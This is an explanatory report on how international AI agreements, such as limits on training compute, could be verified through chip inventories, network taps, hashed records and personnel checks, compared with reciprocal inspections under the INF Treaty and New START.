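# Reciprocal Bilateral Verification and International Inspectorates for AI Agreements

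## What verification is for and the two ways to organise it

Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. It has long been used in arms control, where states that distrusted each other accepted limits on missiles and chemical weapons partly because they had some means of checking. More recently, researchers have asked whether similar methods could support an international agreement on artificial intelligence. A common example is a limit on training, the stage at which a developer uses large amounts of computing power to create an AI system. Two governments might both prefer to have such a limit but still refuse to sign, because a state that complies while its rival secretly keeps training could end up worse off than if it had never agreed.

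The idea of a limit moved closer to mainstream politics in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their systems. Sam Altman of rival OpenAI was among those who agreed, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A year earlier, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, had proposed a more far-reaching plan in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. They made verification a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other.

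Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to much less. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also plan to share testing methods through a new dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In late November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A government can send a warning through an incident channel without allowing inspections, but under a limit on training, each side gives up something valuable and cannot easily see whether the other has done the same.

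### Why a promise needs checking

Game theorists call this problem the prisoner's dilemma. The table below shows scores for one month of an imaginary agreement between states A and B. Higher scores are better, and the numbers are arbitrary.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A cheats** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A scores 3 by keeping it too and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A scores 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by cheating. So A does better by cheating whatever B does. B has the same choices and scores, so both cheat and score 1, when each could have scored 3 if both had kept the limit.

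That holds if the states choose only once. Under a treaty they choose every month, and the answer depends on how long cheating stays hidden. Suppose the contest has a 95 per cent chance each month of continuing for another, and a state that discovers cheating drops the limit, after which both sides race and score 1 point a month each. The contest then lasts 20 months on average, so mutual honesty is worth 60 points to each state. Cheating is worth 100 points if the other side never notices and about 77 if it notices after two years, both more than honesty. It is worth only 57 if the other side notices after one year, and 31 after three months.

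In general, honesty is the better strategy when *δ*ᵏ is greater than (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Here *δ* is the monthly chance of continuing and *k* is the number of months before the other side notices cheating. If *δ* is 0.95, the other side must notice within 13 months. Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even fairly impatient states can sustain cooperation if they check and respond often enough.

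I would not want to lean on thirteen months, or on any other figure from a toy model.

The model assumes that the honest state can still respond once it finds out. If a few months of secret training gave the cheater a lead that the other state could not close by racing later, detection would have to come much sooner. The model also assumes that governments rank the outcomes this way. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also allows for a low-trust "assurance game", in which each state would rather keep the limit so long as it believes the other will. The only motive for cheating is then fear that the other state will cheat, and checks work by easing that fear. Baker argues that weak checks are harmful in either case because they deter less, give each side a reason to cheat before the other does, and make it less likely that anyone stops a violator.

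In the example, detection changed the choice only because a response followed it. Verification produces a judgement about whether a state has kept its word, and enforcement is how the other parties respond, such as by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. Harack and colleagues hold that states need both. They give verification three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting an honest state show that it is honest. The third matters because a government that is keeping a burdensome limit has good reason to want its rival to know.

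Some proposed technology would combine the two jobs. A chip might run at full capability only while it holds a licence from a remote authority, so that whoever checks compliance could also switch the chip off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) urge caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and suggest that several parties should have to approve any such step. They also note that even perfect verification doesn't show whether the rule was a good one. Inspectors might establish that a developer used less computing power than the treaty allows, but the resulting system could still be dangerous.

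### What AI is made of, and why chips are the part to count

An AI model is, roughly, a very large set of numbers and the software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them as huge quantities of text, images or other data are run through the system. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to shape its behaviour. Deployment is putting the finished model to use, and each use is called inference.

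All of this needs data, compute and algorithms, which are the methods, written as code, that turn data into a working model. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity and cooling to run them. According to Harack and colleagues, the largest models in 2025 took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

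Of these ingredients, chips are the easiest to keep track of. Someone can copy an algorithm in seconds or remember the idea behind it. A state can also hand over software and still keep copies, which it cannot do with a chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that advanced AI requires compute, that large clusters are physically conspicuous, and that compute can be measured. The supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

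Inspectors can learn little about how chips are used from counting them, though, because the same chip can train a forbidden model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same hardware, so a cap on chips could become less restrictive over time even if everyone complies. Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that developers will be able to split training among many smaller data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to look beyond the few largest data centres.

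### Is the declaration correct, and is it complete?

Verification usually starts from a declaration, a state's own report of the sites, items or activities that an agreement covers. Under any system, verifiers then have to establish whether the declaration is both correct and complete.

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and reports that the chips spent the last three months running an existing model for customers. To check this, inspectors can visit the building, count the chips and look for evidence of what they ran. That evidence may be hard to find, but the inspectors know where to look and what claim they are testing.

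Completeness is harder to verify because it concerns what the state left out. The state may have an undeclared site that the agreement covers, or an undeclared training run inside a declared building. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to account for all the computing time at known data centres as well as search for hidden ones. Harack and colleagues attribute the difficulty to an asymmetry in the burden of proof. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it once, but no single demonstration proves that it has no secret laboratory.

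The finite supply of chips helps here. Suppose sales records show that a state has acquired a million advanced chips, and inspectors account for 970,000 of them. A secret project could then use at most 30,000, provided the state has no hidden factory or smuggling route. Even with 97 per cent of the chips accounted for, the remainder is on the scale that the largest models needed in 2025. Whether that gap is tolerable depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A state might also create the gap deliberately, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks.

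### Who does the checking

Under reciprocal inspection, the parties check each other under the same rules. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, did this under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and New START on long-range nuclear weapons. Each party's inspectors are its own officials and report to their government, which decides what the findings mean. A state that demands the right to open its rival's server cabinets must expect to grant the same right, which tends to restrain its demands. Reciprocal inspection also suits two states that cannot agree on a neutral inspector. But each state must let a competitor's officials into its data centres, and if the two disagree about a finding, other countries may have only their conflicting accounts to go on.

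An international inspectorate is a standing body with its own staff that inspects states on behalf of all the parties to an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemical weapons. One body can apply the same rules to many states, including states too small to run inspections of their own, and its findings do not come from a rival with a stake in the result. Harack and colleagues consider institutions most useful where three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure together, though they take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an institution. The parties have to trust the body, however, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that a third party whom everyone trusts to audit advanced AI may be hard to find.

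In a third form, delegation, the parties negotiate their own limit and have an existing body check compliance, as the states behind the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did with the IAEA. They don't need to build a new agency or admit each other's inspectors, but they have to work with the existing agency's staff, powers and habits. The IAEA has focused on nuclear material and the OPCW on chemicals, so data centres would be new to both.

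Any of these bodies could also work indirectly, with a national regulator inspecting the companies and the foreign or international inspectors checking the regulator. Civil aviation, shipping and finance have versions of this. Harack and colleagues expect inspecting parties to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, and inspected states to prefer indirect ones, which keep outsiders further from their secrets.

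The IAEA and the missile treaties do different jobs, so comparing them takes some care. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), an essay with James McKeon, separates checks within a state, such as the IAEA's work to detect the diversion of civilian nuclear material, from checks between states that have agreed to restrain their weapons. It criticises writers on AI for often blurring the two. If inspectors did well in one setting and badly in the other, the difference might come mainly from the task rather than from who employed them. Arms control between states also does not always involve reciprocal visits. Monitoring for nuclear tests, for example, relies on an international network of about 300 sensor stations.

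### Four tests

Four tests help in choosing among these arrangements. They condense a longer list of pressures that Baker found in the record of nuclear negotiations, where governments worried about whether the checks would work and also about secrets, expense, disruption, biased inspectors and national sovereignty.

Sovereignty cost is what the inspected state gives up: control over who enters its territory, the privacy of its military and commercial secrets, and sometimes the freedom to refuse a request. Credibility is whether others believe the findings. A clean report has to satisfy the rival state's suspicious legislature, and a report of cheating has to persuade governments that would rather not act on it. Making findings more credible often raises the sovereignty cost. An inspector who could read all of a company's training code would produce a very credible report but would also see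 the company's most valuable property.

Technical capacity covers the people, instruments and money needed for verification. A state with a large AI industry can use its own engineers, while an international body has to recruit them, probably from the same few companies it will inspect. Fit with AI concerns whether a method that worked for missiles or uranium still works for chips. A missile has one purpose and seldom moves without leaving traces, whereas an AI chip usually belongs to a private company, has thousands of legitimate uses, and can switch between them without anyone touching it.

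## Deciding what inspectors of an AI agreement would check

An agreement "to prevent dangerous AI" would give inspectors nothing to measure. Negotiators would first have to replace that goal with claims about particular buildings, chips and models that evidence could show to be false. This can mean settling for a less ideal rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats international approval of a safety case, a developer's reasoned argument that its system is safe, as closer to the ideal. But it works with limits on training compute instead, because researchers still understand AI safety too poorly to say much about how such approval would work.

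Inspectors would do much of the same checking whatever rules an agreement set. Baker and colleagues list rules that governments might want, including safety tests before release, a halt on a risky model, shared access to the best models and limits on military systems. For nearly all of these, inspectors need to establish which models, data and code ran on a state's chips, and can then apply whatever test the agreement specifies. Engineers can therefore start developing the instruments before diplomats have settled the rules.

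### Claims that evidence could settle

The simplest rule inspectors could check is a cap on the compute a developer may use to train any one model, usually counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second but average 40 per cent of that in practice. The run uses 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could check every number in that calculation by counting the chips and measuring how heavily and for how long they were used. But the same model may also have been trained at another site, and inspecting this one would not reveal the compute used there.

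Governments already use training compute to pick out models for extra scrutiny. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that governments mostly rely on developers' own reports of the figure, because nobody has a working technical method for verifying a training run.

A narrower claim is that a particular cluster only runs models and does not train them. Checking this would suit an agreement that paused training but let existing services continue. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, whereas answering a customer takes far fewer chips at a time, so the two tend to differ in network traffic and power use. That difference is only a clue, and better evidence would come from taking a sample of the cluster's recorded outputs, checking that a permitted model produces them, and then showing that the chips had no time left for anything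 else.

The line between running and training a model is also blurry. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it towards the better ones, which means much of the training consists of running the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, leaves open how to handle this. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, raises a separate concern, that researchers will put all their effort into checking that no training takes place. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

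Negotiators might also want inspectors to check that the model a company is serving is the one that passed its safety tests. To do this, inspectors need a fingerprint of the tested model, a record of what the company's chips received and produced, and a way to run the tested model on some of the same inputs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* applies this claim to models that do AI research inside a company, and adds the claim that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo also asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one claim. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the answer.

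According to *A system overview*, total training compute and the split between training and running models are too coarse for checking rules about which models a state may use and for what. The draft proposes that inspectors be able to identify every pass of data through a model. It includes a request for readers' views on whether this is too ambitious, which seems a fair question, since a treaty that only caps training could manage with less detail.

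### Counting chips and accounting for their time

Inspectors already have to check whether there are undeclared sites and whether known sites did undeclared work. Baker and colleagues add two checks on the declared work, which are whether it happened as described and whether it obeyed the rules. A state that means to cheat will exploit whichever check the inspectors do worst, so a system that does most of them very well may still be a poor one.

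They propose six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the parties' own intelligence services. In principle, each layer could be enough to answer all four questions, so the others could still work if one failed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Interviews and whistleblowers seem to fall under oversight, cryptographic records and repeated computations under proof, and chip features, taps and sensors under infrastructure. The categories overlap, because a cable tap also produces the record needed for a proof.

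The obvious first thing to check is an inventory in which the state declares the type, serial number, owner and location of its chips. Inspectors visit a random sample of the declared locations to check that the chips there match the list. To keep the list current, they track new chips from the factory through packaging, sale and installation to destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible because chip production has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when a state joins the agreement.

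That first search looks hard. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips therefore have no known owner, far more than the 20,000 needed for the training run in the example. Governments with legal powers should do better than researchers working from public sources, though it is unclear how much better.

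Still, an inventory needs little new technology. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists possible checks on exported chips that could be in place in about a year. Export controls require only the buyer to account for chips, but a treaty between rivals would require the seller to account for its own as well.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how they were used. Sensors on the racks would record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and analysts would compare the readings with what the declared work should have needed. In the example, 20,000 chips over 90 days provide 1.8 million chip-days. Even if the declared jobs seemed to account for all of them, a 5 per cent error in the estimate could hide 90,000 chip-days, enough to run 1,000 chips secretly for the whole period. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of accounting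 where a small undeclared fraction would not matter much.

Taps on the network cables would give inspectors a closer view by copying the data that passes between racks, servers or individual chips. Inspectors would then look for traffic that the declared work cannot explain. The network equipment could also cap traffic speeds, which would slow large-scale training but leave enough capacity to serve users.

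Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might develop and deploy equipment outside the chip with as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new security features inside chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the taps. To capture all the traffic between chips, manufacturers would have to modify proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip, and narrow error margins might require one device per chip, or millions in all. Both estimates could be right if the equipment that can be built within months is crude.

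### Keeping records and repeating the work

A tap sees a company's most valuable secrets, so the inspected state will not let a rival carry off what it collects. The usual answer is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. *A system overview* proposes a procedure along these lines:

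1. Taps inside the data centre calculate hashes of the traffic as it passes. The inspecting party receives only the hashes, and the inspected state stores the traffic itself.
2. Later, the inspecting party picks some periods at random and asks for the stored traffic.
3. The inspected state enters it into a sealed computing facility on the same site, which recalculates the hashes. If they match, the state has handed over the original data.
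4. Software in the facility checks the data against the agreement and releases only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

The periods a state must explain are chosen at random after it has committed itself, so it cannot know in advance which they will be. To cheat, it would have to falsify everything convincingly or risk being caught. Harack and colleagues would instead examine the data in a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, and where neither party could read the data.

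This kind of evidence also has advocates in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Parties other than the developers would also hold these records.

Who makes the tap matters, because a Chinese one might leave things out and an American one might copy too much. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method does not cover clusters that a state has hidden, and it provides only raw evidence for deciding whether the declared work was lawful. A hash can fail to match because of tampering, but also because of a software bug or a cosmic ray. If governments can always blame an innocent fault, the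 check will not deter anyone. *A system overview* recommends that the parties test for common false alarms and agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch.

A matching hash shows only that the record is the original, so inspectors would repeat some of the work to check that the state described it truthfully. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would choose one at random, load the declared code and the next batch of data, and train to the point where the developer saved the next copy. Their result may not match the developer's exactly, because the same training steps can give slightly different numbers on different machines, but if it is close, that stretch of training probably happened as declared. To check a model in use, inspectors would run it on recorded inputs and compare its answers with the original ones.

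Baker and colleagues warn that a state might engineer code or data to pass a partial repeat without doing the full computation. Researchers have devised further tests to catch such fakes, but the problem remains unsolved. Repeating the declared work also does not show what else the chips were doing, so inspectors need the power readings too, which have the opposite weakness.

An alternative is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that lets one party prove a statement is true without revealing why. A state could in theory use one to prove that it had trained a model by the rules without showing anyone the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that governance researchers find the idea promising but impractical for the largest models.

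The chips might also keep their own records. A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate naming the code and data it had used, which is more detail than any outside sensor could provide. But the inspecting party would be relying on hardware that its rival operates and may have designed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of security. Flaws in the silicon are generally permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

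### Asking the people who would know

A large secret project needs many staff, and any of them could reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Under the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues outline, employees would confidentially see some of their employer's claims and say whether they were true. Regular meetings in person would make it harder for a government to silence them, and the programme could offer them anonymity or money. Inspectors could also interview staff, in the hope that people who are hiding something will contradict each other. In both cases, the parties would limit the questions to matters the agreement covers.

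Of the six layers, the personnel checks are the closest to being ready. They need no new hardware and could also catch tampering with the technical checks, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could give a secret project to a small, carefully watched team, and could shrink that team further if AI systems took over engineering work. Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on personnel checks alone.

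Few of the technical methods have got beyond the laboratory. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed most of them at a May 2026 meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), and Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of servers. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that the centres stayed off. With better tools, governments could switch the machines back on.

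### Which agreements could be verified, and when

Not every AI agreement needs this kind of verification. In 2025, Harack and colleagues sorted possible agreements into five families and judged whether states could verify an example of each straight away or after five years of serious effort. They gave two examples for the regulation family because their answers for the two differed so much.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
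|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
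| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

"Political limits" means that a state handing over chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Pooling is easier to verify, since a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see where their contributions went. Regulation is harder to verify because states must show one another what rules their computations followed, and governments have little experience of doing this.

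The forecast for data centres rests on mostly cautious assumptions. Harack and colleagues allowed for rapid progress in algorithms and for training that is easily divided among sites. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even that work in detail. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The forecast is less cautious in assuming five years of serious effort. Single-rack pilots at the end of 2026 are a start on that effort, but the answer for data centres in 2025 is still "no".

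Weapons are the hardest to inspect because they combine technical obstacles with extreme political sensitivity. A drone is harder to monitor than a data centre, where inspectors can seal the equipment and watch the doors, because it carries its computer with it and its owner could change the software after an inspection. Inspectors who learned enough about a drone's behaviour to be sure that it obeyed the rules might also learn how to defeat it, and few armies would agree to that, however good the instruments were.

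### Small sites, shrinking needs and private models

Even a good system for inspecting large data centres would have trouble with small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, equivalent to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the 20,000 chips in the example were divided among 40 sites, each site would draw only about half a megawatt. Tracking chips from the factory and relying on whistleblowers would work better, because the project would still need 20,000 chips and people to look after the 40 sites. If developers could train on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, chip tracking would fail too.

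Missed chips become a bigger problem as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, the 20,000-chip project would need only 2,500 chips, and an inventory that misses 30,000 chips would leave room for twelve such projects instead of one. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does. The search also received less attention than the monitoring in the eight proposals they compared.

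Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to delay access to a particular capability rather than prevent it for ever, giving governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before everyone has them. States could extend the delay by limiting chip production or restricting research that makes algorithms more efficient. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code, and concedes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Checking them would be intrusive, because inspectors would examine what scientists work on as well as what machines do.

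A badly chosen claim can also fail to cover the most capable systems. A rule that a company must test a model before public release would not cover its strongest models if it kept them for internal use. The company could use those models to speed up its own research, which worries many people in the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank that also wants the government to prepare verification measures with China.

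A cap on training compute would cover a private model, since it applies before anyone decides whether to release the model. Rules on use would have to cover a company's internal clusters as well as its public services. Even then, a small team using a powerful model may need so few chips that the activity falls within the sensors' margin of error, and so few people that nobody reports it. Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and the network taps might detect it.

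### Which checks need a trusted third party

Rival states could count chips and read power meters themselves. They could agree on one simple design for the meters and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. They could also exchange hashes, since a spy could learn almost nothing from them.

Examining the data behind the hash is harder. Neither government will send its companies' models to the other's laboratory, so repeating a training run or testing a model requires a facility that both sides trust, which a third country might host. *A system overview* proposes to reduce the trust needed by having each side's own processors repeat the calculation inside a sealed facility and compare answers, but both governments would still have to trust that the facility was properly sealed.

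Whistleblowers also have reason to prefer a third party. An engineer who reports to a rival government's officials may look like a traitor at home, while reporting to an international body would at least be easier to defend. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. However, they expect a third party to take longer to set up. It would also have no intelligence service, so it would depend heavily on what governments chose to tell it about hidden data centres.

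## Running state-to-state inspections: the INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never to build more. Each country sent its own officers to inspect the other, without a third party. Neither had much experience with such inspections. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for over 30 years, but the nearest precedent was a 1986 agreement that let 35 states observe one another's large military exercises, and those states made only five inspections under it in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 in its first full year, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency.

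New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, used a simpler version of the INF Treaty's verification routine. Under both treaties, the parties exchanged data, reported changes, inspected at short notice, signed a joint report and took disputes to a joint commission.

### From declaration to signed report

When they signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and piece of support equipment it covered. The treaty text, in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, records, for example, nine missiles and nine launchers at the Soviet base at Postavy, and gives the base's latitude and longitude to the nearest second. Each side updated its figures when the treaty took effect and every six months after that.

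Between updates, the two sides sent notifications through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. A side gave at least 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles. When it moved a missile, it had to report the journey within 48 hours of its end. The report had to list the missile's locations along the way, with at least one for every four days. If inspectors found fewer missiles at a base than the last update listed, they could check whether a notification accounted for the difference.

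The first inspection began on 1 July 1988, when a team led by Colonel Lawrence Kelley landed in Moscow. The Americans had given 16 hours' notice of their arrival but had not said which base they wanted to see. They had to wait at least four hours before naming it, and they chose Rechitsa, a base for SS-20 missiles in what is now Belarus. Their Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get them there, which left the base little time to hide anything. The commander briefed them for about an hour, using a diagram of where each item was. The inspectors could have stayed for 24 hours but finished in about eight.

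Kelley and the leader of the Soviet escorts then signed a report in English and Russian, and each side kept a copy. The report had to be factual, recording the type of inspection, the site, and how many missiles, launchers and other items the team had counted. The officers didn't have to say whether anyone had broken the treaty, which their governments would decide later. They could therefore agree on the counts even if they disagreed about what the treaty meant.

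In the first 60 days, American teams made 114 of these baseline inspections, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams made 31. Together, the teams counted 7,681 items. They also measured and weighed the missiles so that later inspectors could check them against agreed dimensions.

After the baseline inspections, each side could make a limited number of short-notice inspections a year. These were routine, so neither side had to allege a violation. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The decline made sense because both sides had to destroy their last missiles by mid-1991. After that, inspectors mostly returned to former bases to check that nothing had come back.

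Both sides used their full quotas at first. By June 1994 each had made 105 quota inspections, the maximum allowed over three years at 20 a year and three at 15, according to a tally on the Federation of American Scientists' website. When the inspections ended in May 2001, the Americans had carried out 540 of all kinds and the Soviet Union and its successor states 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). If the two counts are comparable and leave out the resident monitoring, the Americans kept using their full quota after 1994, while Russia and the other successor states used less than half of theirs. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), issued the same month, gives totals of 851 and 540, but this looks like a mistake, since 851 is the sum of 540 and 311.

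None of these visits could test whether a declaration was complete, because inspectors could go only to sites the other side had declared, including those it had since closed. If the Soviet Union had kept missiles in an unlisted depot, the United States would have had to find them with satellites and other intelligence.

### Watching missiles destroyed and watching a factory gate

Elimination inspections were the simplest kind. The inspected state announced what it would destroy and where, and the other side's inspectors watched, so each side knew how many missiles to subtract from the other's declared list. The Soviet Union blew up many of its missiles, while the United States burned out rocket motors on fixed stands. The treaty also let each side dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States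 sent 129 teams between 1988 and 1991 to watch the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles. The United States destroyed 846 of its own.

Making sure that nobody built replacements was harder, because the Soviet Union was still making a similar missile. Its factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. They differed most clearly inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. Satellite photographs of the railcars could not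 show this 20-centimetre difference because the canisters were sealed.

The negotiators therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gate day and night for 13 years. The inspectors could not go inside, but they patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and later X-rayed the missile in its canister with a machine called CargoScan. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened. Anyone trying to smuggle out an SS-20 would have had to get it past the X-ray and avoid having its canister picked for opening.

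The United States had no factory in the same position, so the Soviet Union got the right to monitor the gate of a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. Hercules, a private company, owned the plant and still used it for other work. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and Soviet inspectors could watch all those that left and measure the cargo of the larger ones. The Americans offered Magna for the sake of reciprocity, although it was a far less useful site to monitor than Votkinsk.

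Contractors from the Hughes Technical Services Company filled up to 23 of the 30 American places for resident monitors at Votkinsk. The monitors lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, and their hosts often refused. The INF monitoring stopped on 31 May 2001. American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk gate under START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, but that treaty did not provide for monitoring at Magna, as the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* notes. START I also did not allow X-ray imaging, according to *Making the World Safer*, published by DTRA, the American defence agency that took over the inspections.

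### Settling disputes without a judge

The INF parties took disagreements to the Special Verification Commission, a committee of their own diplomats and experts that met in Geneva whenever either side asked. No outside judge sat on it. The commission spent much of its time on practical details, such as how to measure a railcar or where a perimeter patrol could walk. In December 1989 the two sides recorded the agreed procedures in a long memorandum, which they had amended 16 times by 2001. The commission met 26 times in the 13 years to 2001.

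The hardest early test of the inspections at Votkinsk came from CargoScan, the X-ray imaging system for the factory gate. Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging equipment there, but in February 1990 Soviet officials at Votkinsk objected to how the Americans planned to run it, citing X-ray safety and the storage of images on magnetic tape. On 1 March, a missile came out of the factory and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviet side said the machine was not yet approved. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar carrying the missile in a building in the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the dispute.

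On 9 March Soviet officials took the railcar away unscanned and sent out two more. The American commander protested, had photographs taken and asked to see inside the first canister, which the Soviet side opened. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, complained to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts sent by the two governments then spent five days in Votkinsk agreeing on changes to the procedure, and the scanner was running by the end of March. The Federation of American Scientists calls the episode the one major exception to a smooth record at the two gates.

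It probably helped that the inspectors had other ways to check. Without the scanner, they could still measure the railcars and look into a canister, so the United States had some information about what passed during the month-long dispute. Both sides also accepted the right itself and were arguing about how to use it. The commission failed to resolve the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, 18 years after INF inspections had ended. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) concludes that governments should take such concerns to a commission early and in private, since a public accusation tends to harden into a fixed position.

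### New START: counting weapons that both sides kept

The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered, so a single one left over in 1992 would have proved a violation. New START instead limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Finding a deployed warhead did not prove a violation unless the total exceeded 1,550, and no inspector could see all the warheads at once. Inspectors verifying a limit on AI training would face the same difficulty, because most of the chips they found would be doing permitted work.

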